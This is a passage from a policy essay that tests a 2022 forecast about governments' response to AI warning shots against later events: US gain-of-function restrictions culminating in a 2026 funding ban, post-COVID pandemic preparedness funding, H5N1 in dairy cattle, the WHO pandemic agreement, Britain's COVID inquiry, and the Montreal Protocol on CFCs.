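In early 2023, the advisory board proposed closing these gaps by dropping the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work and reviewing experiments that could turn a harmless virus into a pandemic threat, a category the 2017 definition could miss. The recommendations were not binding and stopped no projects. Congress had already gone somewhat further in a spending act of December 2022, two months after Soares's post. The act required the White House to review the rules and barred the health department from funding work on potential pandemic pathogens by foreign entities in countries of concern.

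The Biden administration issued new rules in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes them to COVID-19 and worries about American-funded studies in Wuhan, and describes them as narrower than a proposal officials had floated the year before. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the rules replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories and included threats to crops and livestock. The rules again covered only federally funded research, and they mostly required closer review of the work rather than an end to it. However, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) lists seven countries, including China and Russia, where the rules prohibited federal funding for the covered experiments. Institutions had a year to prepare before the rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

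### Executive Order 14292 and the ban of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. He told officials to replace that policy within 120 days and to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. In June, NIH (2025) announced that it would end its support for such research by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend its support for all other dangerous gain-of-function research.

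NIH applied the pause broadly. Staff at its infectious-disease institute listed every project that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not. The agency's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and ordered a pause for the full list, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. A protest letter from the American Society for Microbiology, or ASM (2025), on behalf of 40 organisations referred to dozens of suspended grants, which is probably more than the 2014 pause affected. Some of the grants were for work on tuberculosis, and the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease, objected that all the suspended tuberculosis projects had already passed peer review and complied with existing safety rules.

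The replacement policy arrived more than ten months late. It bears the date 20 July 2026, and NIH released it on 28 July. In it the United States Government (2026) prohibits federal funding for any experiment that meets two conditions. The experiment must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
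- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or more transmissible;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

To fall under the ban, research must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has opposed this research for years, concludes that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, as well as the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which American scientists completed in 2005.

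The new rules differ most from the earlier ones in how they treat borderline projects. Under the 2017 framework, a committee could approve a dangerous experiment if the benefits seemed worth the risk. The new independent review body is supposed to recommend a borderline project only if it falls outside the ban, and researchers must change their experiments to meet that condition. But a footnote tells officials to weigh the value of research that helps produce medicines or vaccines, and agencies can ask for a faster review in a public health emergency or for national security. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

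In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called this the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. That is accurate if he meant a standing ban, since officials had always described the 2014 measure as temporary. It is unclear how much research the ban will stop, because officials must judge whether a project poses a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, which rules it out, or only has the potential for one, which sends it to review. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter controls, as saying that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". In September RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences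 Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt defined, objective criteria for that reason.

Much also depends on steps that were still due in the autumn of 2026. The government had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish its guidance for institutions and its list of foreign entities of concern. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, did not mention the guidance in its 17 November summary of the policy, though a short newsletter entry could have left it out. The grants that NIH flagged in 2025 were still on hold in early September 2026, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the suspension will end once the guidance and the review body are in place, and that officials will then assess the flagged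 projects under the new rules. Some of the research that stopped in 2025 may therefore resume under the ban's own procedures.

### Private and foreign laboratories

A company that takes no federal money can still do any of these experiments without violating the policy. The government "strongly" encourages such companies to adopt similar oversight and warns that refusing could count against them in later applications for federal funds. Universities and firms that receive federal life-sciences money must report privately funded work of this kind each year, but they don't have to stop it. According to a footnote in the policy, ending all such research in the United States would require a statute. Trump's order had separately called for a strategy on research without federal funding, as the CITI Program, a compliance training provider, points out. Fourteen months later, the policy assigned the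 question to a working group. Since 2023, Florida has banned research likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens, regardless of how it is funded.

The United States can restrict research abroad only by withdrawing its own money. The policy bars federal funding for all life-sciences research in countries of concern, including harmless work, and requires a risk assessment for projects elsewhere that could pose a threat. American support for foreign science was already shrinking for other reasons. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* found that NIH awarded 38% fewer grants with foreign components in 2025 and 2026 than in the three years before. Most of those grants did not involve dangerous viruses.

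No other major scientific power appears to have imposed a comparable ban, and the global ban that Soares wanted does not exist. China's biosecurity law, in force since April 2021, requires laboratories to get approval for high-risk biotechnology or to register it. Since 2015, Canada has licensed laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens regardless of who funds them, so its law is broader than the American policy in that respect. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he published the ferret paper. The World Health Organization issued advice on high-risk life sciences in 2022, but it can't compel anyone to follow it. Neither the treaty against biological weapons nor the WHO's 2025 pandemic agreement prohibits gain-of-function research for peaceful purposes.

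### The dispute over the merits

Virologists who defend the research point out that dangerous viruses evolve naturally. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that funded the ferret experiments, argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, and that scientists had to stay ahead of it. Scientists who know which mutations help bird flu spread between mammals can look for those mutations in farm samples and start on a vaccine early. Researchers also alter pathogens for more routine reasons, such as learning how a bacterium becomes resistant to a new drug before patients start taking it. The American Society for Microbiology warned in July 2026 that the new ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's strategy chief said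 the country should instead spend money on safer facilities and training.

Opponents answer that the promised benefits never arrived. In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson writes that Fauci's institute had no analysis of risks and benefits before it funded the work, and that virologists have yet to predict a pandemic. In a later essay, *Headwinds and harm*, he distinguishes dangerous natural viruses, which he thinks scientists have a duty to study, from viruses that researchers have made more dangerous. He notes that when an Andes hantavirus outbreak struck a cruise ship, scientists already knew from ordinary research that the virus could pass between people. He asks defenders for one case in which dangerous gain-of-function work helped to produce a test, a drug or a vaccine. Wain-Hobson is a campaigner, but his question is reasonable when applied to the ferret experiments. It has less force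 against the tuberculosis studies, and much of the argument since 2025 has been about whether officials can tell the two kinds of work apart.

Attempts to calculate the risk have not settled the dispute. In 2014 Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, used past rates of laboratory infection to estimate that each year of work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus in a single laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier, allowing for the precautions in his own laboratory, calculated that such an accident would happen less than once in a billion years. A consulting firm produced a very long risk assessment for the government in 2016, but the data on accidents were poor and still are.

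COVID-19 has not settled the dispute over gain-of-function research, partly because nobody knows where the virus came from. Many of the first known patients lived near or had links to a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, which points to a natural origin. But the Wuhan Institute of Virology collected and altered bat coronaviruses, and The Economist reports that it later refused to share records that might have helped investigators. America's National Intelligence Council leans towards a natural origin, while the CIA has leaned towards a laboratory origin since January 2025, both with low confidence. Even proof of a leak would not settle the dispute, because a worker could have caught an unmodified virus from a bat sample.

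Policymakers acted on the possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, although doubt about its origin probably delayed the restrictions. Bhattacharya, a prominent supporter of the laboratory theory, has said that he wants to make sure "a Wuhan situation never happens again". The Biden administration took no official position on the origin, but it also tightened the rules partly because of Wuhan.

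### Does the restriction change the forecast?

In 2022, Soares faced the question of whether a restriction on gain-of-function research would change his forecast for AI. By his own reasoning it should, since a ban is evidence that governments can respond to a warning shot if the absence of one was evidence that they cannot. A forecaster who thought a ban very unlikely should also change his forecast more when one is imposed than he did when none was.

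On the hopeful reading, "approximately nothing" is now wrong. The United States has forbidden its agencies to fund the experiments Soares had in mind, backed the rule with serious penalties and stopped dozens of projects. Two administrations that agreed on very little both tightened the rules. The government also overcame more resistance than Soares expected. He had described the opposition as a handful of excited researchers, but 40 organisations signed the letter of July 2025, and nobody has found a definition that covers the ferret experiments without also covering the tuberculosis laboratories. If the request was harder to meet than he thought, the government deserves less blame for its inaction before 2022 and more credit for the later ban.

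The same facts also support a pessimistic reading. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began, which is within the normal wait for major legislation but could be far too slow for a danger that grows quickly. Even Wain-Hobson, who is delighted with the new policy, writes that after COVID-19 "nothing much happened in the US" until 2024. The motives were also partly partisan. COSSA's *NIH Suspends Gain of Function Research* notes that gain-of-function research had become a grievance of congressional Republicans, and the decisive change followed an election that put someone who believes the laboratory theory in charge of NIH. The same president's first administration had lifted the funding pause in 2017. A government that reverses its policy because the issue has become partisan has not obviously become better at judging danger, and it might as easily have adopted the opposite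 policy.

Both readings contain much truth, and together they support a modest revision. The 2026 policy is binding action by the standard set out earlier, and COVID-19 had produced no such action when Soares wrote. The policy is not yet an adequate response, because it doesn't cover privately funded research or most of the world's laboratories. Because it came about through partisan politics, it is weaker evidence that governments are generally competent. It is better evidence on Bensinger's question of whether outsiders can get a government to do more than it otherwise would. Critics such as Lipsitch and Wain-Hobson had pressed for controls for over a decade before an administration took up their cause, though they could not choose when that happened.

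The next test will be whether the policy survives. No statute protects it, and the White House must review it at least every four years. The 2014 funding pause lasted just over three years before a new administration ended it, and the administration that wrote the 2024 rules left office before they were due to take effect. Trump can keep the ban until he leaves office in January 2029. A law that extended it to private laboratories would be much harder to undo, but the Republicans who have pushed hardest for one will lose control of the Senate in January 2027, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

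## Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

Soares also complained in 2022 that governments had put no serious money into measures that would help against the next pandemic, such as vaccine infrastructure. This claim is easier to check than his claim about dangerous research, because budgets are public. But these governments had just produced COVID-19 vaccines faster than anyone had produced a vaccine before.

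### Vaccines in under a year

Chinese scientists uploaded the genome of the new virus to a public database in early January 2020. Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later. Heather Hallett, the head of Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, says in her April 2026 *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* that developing a vaccine usually takes 10 to 20 years. Her inquiry estimated that vaccination saved about 450,000 lives in England alone, according to Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds*.

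The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, spent roughly $18 billion. It ordered hundreds of millions of vaccine doses before the trials finished, so that companies could expand production without risking much of their own money. Few governments had ever taken such a risk on a medicine, and the benefits were worth many times the cost.

Governments did much worse at controlling the virus before vaccines arrived. The first American test kits were faulty, and more than a million Americans eventually died. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the response of Britain's four governments as "too little, too late". Officials could buy vaccines from companies that wanted to sell them, but an early lockdown meant imposing large burdens on the public while few people were ill.

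### The American ledger

In March 2021, President Biden asked for $30 billion over four years to refill the national stockpile, speed up work on vaccines and treatments, and train staff. By that summer, Democrats in Congress were considering as little as $5 billion, according to The Hill's *Democrats consider scaling back new funds to fight next pandemic*. In September, the White House lowered its request to $15 billion, as a first payment on a $65 billion plan lasting seven to ten years.

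The money was meant to be part of Build Back Better, Biden's main social and climate bill. *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021), by the health research group KFF, lists $3 billion for preparedness in the November version: $1.4 billion for laboratories, $1.3 billion for vaccines, drugs and supplies, and $300 million for the drug regulator. Reports of $10 billion included another $7 billion for general public health work. In December Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, refused to support the bill, citing inflation and the pandemic. Goodkind (2021) declared the bill dead in Fortune. The smaller act that Congress passed in its place in August 2022 had no money for pandemic preparedness.

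The participants in the 2022 discussion who remembered losing $30 billion were simplifying, because Democrats themselves had removed between two thirds and nine tenths of the money, depending on what counts as preparedness, before Manchin ended the bill. They had cut the whole package from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, and preparedness was competing with programmes such as paid leave and universal preschool. In The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*, Representative Ritchie Torres blamed the lack of organised advocacy and suggested that Congress had amnesia about the worst of COVID-19.

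Some advocates did lobby for the full $30 billion, which partly answers the readers who doubted Soares's account of a valiant effort. Gabe Bankman-Fried founded Guarding Against Pandemics, which led the campaign, with money from his brother Sam, then a cryptocurrency billionaire and a leading donor to effective altruist causes. Twenty-five organisations, including the Mayo Clinic, signed a letter to Congress, and a poll by the think tank Data for Progress found that 71% of voters supported the spending. However, the think tank was also working with the campaign, and one cannot tell from a poll how many people would change their vote over the issue. The campaign was well funded and had allies in the White House and the Senate, but it failed. It had lasted less than a year when the bill collapsed, and Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune vanished in November 2022.

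The main decisions about American pandemic money since then were as follows.

| Date | Decision | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Preparedness money in the American Rescue Plan | $10 billion | Became law |
| March 2021 | Biden's preparedness request | $30 billion over four years | Failed with Build Back Better |
| March 2022 | Request for more COVID-19 money | $22.5 billion | Congress dropped it |
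| March 2022 | Preparedness request in the 2023 budget | $88 billion over five years | Congress did not provide it |
| April 2023 | Project NextGen, for better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments | $5 billion | Went ahead with leftover relief money; partly cancelled in 2025 |
| June 2023 | Recovery of unspent relief money | Nearly $28 billion | Became law |
| May 2025 | Proposed cut to the health department for 2026 | $33 billion | Congress refused |

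The $22.5 billion was for tests and treatments during an ongoing pandemic. Fierce Healthcare's *Congress cuts COVID-19 funds loose from $1.5T spending package* reports that negotiators agreed on $15.6 billion and then removed it, which the House speaker blamed on Republican resistance. Emergency money had become hard to get within two years of the first lockdowns. The recovery of unspent money in 2023 was less damaging than its size suggests. Slightly less than half came from health accounts, by the count in ASA's *COVID-19 Rescissions* (2023), and the Biden administration protected the money for new vaccines.

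Congress also passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act in December 2022. It set up a permanent White House office for pandemic policy, made the CDC's director subject to Senate confirmation, and updated the rules for the stockpile and for collecting data on disease. But an American statute can authorise a programme without funding it, and this one brought little new money. The older law behind much of the preparedness system partly lapsed in September 2023. Axios (2024) reported that its renewal had stalled in March 2024, and a deal to renew it was dropped from a spending bill that December.

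The combined regular budget of the stockpile and BARDA, the agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and treatments for emergencies, grew from about $1.2 billion in 2019 to about $2 billion in 2024. Congress kept up the increase after most people had stopped thinking about COVID-19. But the White House plan of 2021 would have cost between $6.5 billion and $9 billion a year.

Even the full $65 billion plan was cheap compared with the harm it was meant to prevent. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, counting lost lives and health as well as lost output. By that estimate, the plan would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another such pandemic by about 0.4 percentage points, even without counting any reduction in the harm a pandemic would do. Soares exaggerated when he wrote that governments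 had provided no serious money, since $10 billion in funding became law in 2021, but he was close to right given the scale of the danger.

### Cancellations in 2025

The second Trump administration moved to cut much of what remained. In March 2025 the health department tried to take back about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants, mostly from state and local health departments, but a judge blocked this in the states that sued. In May it cancelled contracts worth up to $766 million with Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other influenza strains with pandemic potential. In August it began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the kind that had gone fastest from genome to injection in 2020. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Most specialists disagreed, and pointed out that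 no other method lets a manufacturer switch to a new virus so quickly. The department still funded some pandemic vaccine work, putting $500 million into an older method based on whole, inactivated viruses.

Congress did more than the administration to protect preparedness. The administration's budget request would have cut the health department by 26.2% and closed the CDC's preparedness and response programme, arguing that states could do the work better. CT Mirror (2026) reported that Congress rejected the request. But Congress could not make the president use the White House pandemic office it had created in 2022. The earlier outbreaks suggested that permanent agencies outlast stockpiles, and this office still formally exists, but by mid-2025 journalists were reporting that it had almost no staff.

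### Bird flu in dairy cattle

On 25 March 2024 the US agriculture department announced that it had found H5N1 bird flu in dairy cows in Texas and Kansas. Genetic evidence suggests that the virus passed from a bird to a cow in late 2023 and then spread between herds for about four months before anyone identified it. Nobody routinely tested cattle for influenza, and the discovery came from samples that farm vets sent in from sick cows.

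The outbreak was a fair test of whether surveillance had improved since 2020. In April 2024 the drug regulator found traces of the virus in about one in five samples of shop milk, when officials had confirmed only about three dozen infected herds. Pasteurisation kills the virus, so the milk was safe, but the disease had clearly spread to far more herds than officials had counted. From 29 April farmers had to test milking cows before moving them to another state. The agriculture department did not order nationwide testing of raw milk until 6 December, more than eight months after the virus was first found in cows. By then California alone had hundreds of infected herds. By the end of 2025 the virus had reached more than 1,000 herds in 19 states.

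Human infections were also easy to miss. The United States confirmed 71 human cases of H5 bird flu between early 2024 and the end of 2025, and 41 of those patients had been exposed to dairy cattle. Two patients died, neither of them infected by cows. When the CDC tested the blood of 115 dairy workers in two states, it found signs of recent infection in eight, several of whom recalled no symptoms. Many workers were immigrants who had reasons to avoid officials, and many farmers did not want their herds tested.

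The country had better tools than before. Public laboratories had a working test for H5 viruses from the start, which they had lacked for the new coronavirus in February 2020, and a sewage-monitoring network that the CDC had set up during the pandemic picked up traces of the virus. The government also had a bird-flu vaccine and ordered nearly five million finished doses, but it never offered them to farm workers. Finland did offer vaccination to its own at-risk workers in 2024. The United States was slow to use its tools because using them meant imposing costs on an industry that the agriculture department exists partly to promote. The CDC ended its emergency response in July 2025, when new human cases had become rare. The virus has not spread from person to person in the United States, so the delays have done little harm so far, though officials could not have known in 2024 that they would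 be so limited in effect.

### The WHO agreement and its missing annex

International efforts produced many documents but relatively little funding. Since 2022, the World Bank has hosted the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries pay for surveillance, laboratories and health workers. Its first two rounds of grants came to about $885 million. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated that such work needed an additional $10.5 billion in international funding every year.

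In June 2024, WHO members also amended the International Health Regulations, which they had rewritten after SARS. The amendments created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency" and required every state to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. They took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

The larger project was a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted on 20 May 2025 and which the WHO describes as legally binding. Countries that join must plan to prevent and detect outbreaks, strengthen their health systems and cooperate on research and supplies. But many of these duties apply only "as appropriate" or as far as national law and resources allow, and countries face no penalty for ignoring them. Article 22 states that the WHO gains no power to order lockdowns or vaccination. Even Rebel News'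 *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), which is hostile to the agreement, acknowledges this.

The most concrete obligation falls on participating manufacturers. In a pandemic, each would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its current production of vaccines, treatments and tests, donating at least half of that share and selling the rest at an affordable price. In return, companies and scientists would get quick access to samples and genetic data from new pathogens. Countries have not agreed on the annex on sharing these materials and benefits, which is supposed to settle who counts as a participating manufacturer and what the contracts will contain.

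Richer countries want an open database that researchers can use immediately, as they did in January 2020. Poorer countries shared information during COVID-19 and then waited while others bought several doses per citizen, so they want firm guarantees in exchange for data. Some propose a database open only to users who have signed a contract with the WHO. A similar arrangement already exists for influenza samples. Suerie Moon, who studies global health in Geneva, told KBIA in *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) that the agreement was in "continued limbo" after the September 2026 talks. Ramakrishnan (2026) gave a more positive account of the same week in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for a group that campaigns for poorer countries. He reported a calm atmosphere and some convergence, and a few delegations told him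 there was no reason to rush.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and met for two more weeks in November without finishing it. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Countries cannot begin to ratify the agreement until the annex is complete, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*. The agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect, so it does not yet bind any country. By comparison, WHO members had new regulations in force within about four years of SARS.

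The United States will probably stay outside the pandemic agreement. Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office, and the US government says it took effect on 22 January 2026. The withdrawal deprived the WHO of its largest funder and left the agreement without a country that develops many of the world's new vaccines.

### A British optimist and the public inquiry

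The British reader of Soares's 2022 post who had found policy easy to influence wondered whether this was due to luck, a difference between countries or a better method of advocacy.

Later events partly support the account. Britain published a resilience framework in 2022 and a biological security strategy in 2023, built a national centre for data in emergencies, and made its risk register more open. The public inquiry is a harder test. Its first report, in July 2024, counted more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19 and concluded that better preparation might have avoided some of them, according to Civil Service World. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, made ten recommendations. The UK government (2025) replied within her six-month deadline that it "broadly" agreed, and it had already set up the single ministerial committee on resilience that she wanted.

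The government's response fell short of Hallett's recommendations in several details. She had asked for the prime minister or a deputy to chair the committee, but the government gave the job to another minister. She had also asked it to abolish the system in which one department leads on each risk, as the health department had on pandemics. The government kept that system but gave the Cabinet Office a larger role. It also said that publishing the findings of a large exercise could take up to twelve months, not the three she wanted. Ministers did not commit to what she considered her most important proposal, an independent body, set up by law, to advise on preparations and assess them. *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reported the omission at the time. When Hallett pressed the point, McFadden (2025), the minister responsible,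 referred her to a review that was still under way.

Britain carried out the promised pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. The country's record on vaccine manufacturing is mixed. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025) cites evidence from Clive Dix, a former head of the government's vaccine taskforce, about weak manufacturing capacity and the failure of a national vaccine centre. The government, which had paid for much of the centre, sold it to a private company in 2022. Moderna has since opened a British plant under a ten-year deal with the government, which provides some manufacturing capacity.

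The reader can therefore be optimistic about strategies, committees and promises, which are easy for ministers to provide. But ministers did not accept a permanent critic, even when urged to by a public inquiry with far more authority than any outside adviser.

### Emergency response and prevention

Governments performed so differently in responding to COVID-19 and in preparing for the next pandemic that a single overall assessment would misrepresent both. Once COVID-19 was killing their citizens, they spent enormous sums and took large technical risks. But the US Congress would not spend even a small fraction as much to make another pandemic less likely or less damaging, and WHO members spent years on a treaty that is not in force.

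If an AI system did serious but limited harm and left time to react, the vaccine programme would be a reasonable precedent for a fast and expensive response. But if the danger can't be reversed once it arrives, as Soares believes, governments have to act on a warning beforehand, and their record on pandemic preparedness is the better guide.

The two tasks are also connected. The COVID-19 vaccines were developed quickly in 2020 partly because scientists studying MERS had already worked out how to stabilise the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. That research had seemed to be preparation for a disease most Americans would never encounter. Cancelling mRNA projects could therefore slow the response to the next pandemic, even if the government is again willing to spend as much as it needs to.

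## The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

When Kokotajlo asked for examples of governments acting sanely on a hard problem, one of the first suggestions was the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It is probably also the strongest. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments ended nearly all production of CFCs decades before the worst of the harm would have arrived. By contrast, governments have done badly at preventing harm from pandemics. Critics say the case proves little because CFCs were easy to give up.

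### From a theory to a treaty

A layer of ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage crops and cause more skin cancer. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) since the 1930s because they don't burn and aren't poisonous, first in refrigerators and later in spray cans, foams and air conditioners. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down.

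In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out how CFCs destroy ozone. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then loses that atom to a free oxygen atom and can react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

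Before anyone had observed a loss of ozone, many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs as a propellant in nearly all of them. Spray cans had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans, but most of Western Europe did not.

Then progress stalled. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, while the danger seemed to shrink as the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 recognised ozone depletion as a global problem (World Meteorological Organization [WMO], 2025) and committed its members to research and observation, but it required no cuts.

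In May 1985, two months after the convention, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. NASA's software had flagged similar satellite readings as probable errors. NASA's scientists checked the readings and found that the loss covered an area the size of a continent.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Richer countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and halve it by 1998. They also had to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. These terms were binding but too weak to stop chlorine in the stratosphere from rising through the next century. In London in 1990, members agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen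 in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Without these later agreements, the protocol would have counted as binding action but failed the test of adequacy.

### The recovery so far

By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The atmosphere responds much more slowly because CFCs last for decades. ECO Magazine's *Montreal Protocol Emerges as a Powerful Climate Treaty* reports that by 2020 the chlorine entering the stratosphere from these substances was 11.5% below its 1993 peak. Over Antarctica, the level of ozone-depleting substances has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the hole appeared, according to figures in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

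The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. The missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Scientists attribute this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports an estimate by Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak.

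WMO and the UN's environment programme sponsor a scientific assessment of ozone depletion every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Antarctic date may be slipping, since ABC Audio puts it in the 2070s. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

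Part of the remaining problem comes from a treaty exemption that lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as raw material for other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this because they expected only 0.5% to leak and the use to decline. A study in *Nature Communications* found that the use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now leaks. At current rates, these leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

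### How much did the ozone hole cause?

Governments began negotiating in 1982. At Vienna, before the British paper reported the ozone hole, they decided to resume talks on binding controls and aim for an agreement in 1987. The popular story, that scientists found a hole and governments then banned the chemicals that made it, leaves out these earlier steps.

Governments also signed the protocol before scientists knew what caused the hole. The reactions that Molina and Rowland described could not explain such a sudden loss over one continent. Some scientists blamed air currents or the solar cycle, while others correctly suspected a different kind of chlorine chemistry. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on their surfaces turn chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone quickly once sunlight returns in spring. The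 decisive measurements came from aircraft that flew into the hole in August and September 1987, and the researchers announced their first results two weeks after the signing.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stresses in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* that the negotiators deliberately left Antarctica out of their discussions because nobody could explain the ozone hole, and that they acted on predictions about the global ozone layer. He describes the treaty as a precaution and credits scientists and persistent diplomacy, much of it American, though he is not a neutral judge of American diplomacy. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, also doubts in his later history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, that the hole explains the agreement. He gives more weight to an international scientific assessment published in 1986, which made it hard for any government to keep denying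 that growing CFC use would deplete ozone. The assessment allowed a small group of American officials to propose a near-total phase-out, which made a 50% cut look like a compromise.

Both accounts probably understate the hole's influence. The political scientist Karen Litfin has argued that it changed the mood of the talks even though it was officially off the agenda, and delegates are unlikely to have forgotten the satellite pictures. But nobody can say whether they would have agreed to weaker limits without the hole, perhaps the freeze that European governments preferred.

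The evidence is much clearer for what happened afterwards. Once scientists tied the hole to chlorine, and an expert panel reported in March 1988 that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, governments took less than three years to go from agreeing to halve CFCs to agreeing to abolish them. The visible warning therefore sped up a process that a scientific theory had started.

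### Were CFCs easy to give up?

Anders Sandberg's rule is that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. It fitted CFCs well by the late 1990s but not in 1987, when the world was making about a million tonnes a year. Factories could cheaply replace CFCs in spray cans but had no proven replacement for refrigerators, car air conditioners or cleaning circuit boards. The leading candidate for refrigeration, HFC-134a, was not in commercial production and still had to undergo years of toxicity tests.

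Manufacturers expected the new refrigerants to cost several times as much as CFCs. They were roughly right, but the refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Replacing CFCs in other uses cost less than almost anyone had expected. Electronics companies had considered their CFC solvent almost indispensable, until some found that they could clean circuit boards with a solvent made from citrus peel, or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. Northern Telecom, a Canadian manufacturer, spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million. By 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that abolishing CFCs would cost about a third less per kilogram than it had expected in 1988 for halving them.

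Much of this innovation happened because of the treaty. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, with about a quarter of the world market, had largely stopped its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation receded. No customer would pay more for a new chemical while the old one was legal. In 1986 the company began to support international limits and told officials that it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It still opposed drastic cuts, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman wrote to three senators that the science did not justify them. Later that month, after the expert panel's report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

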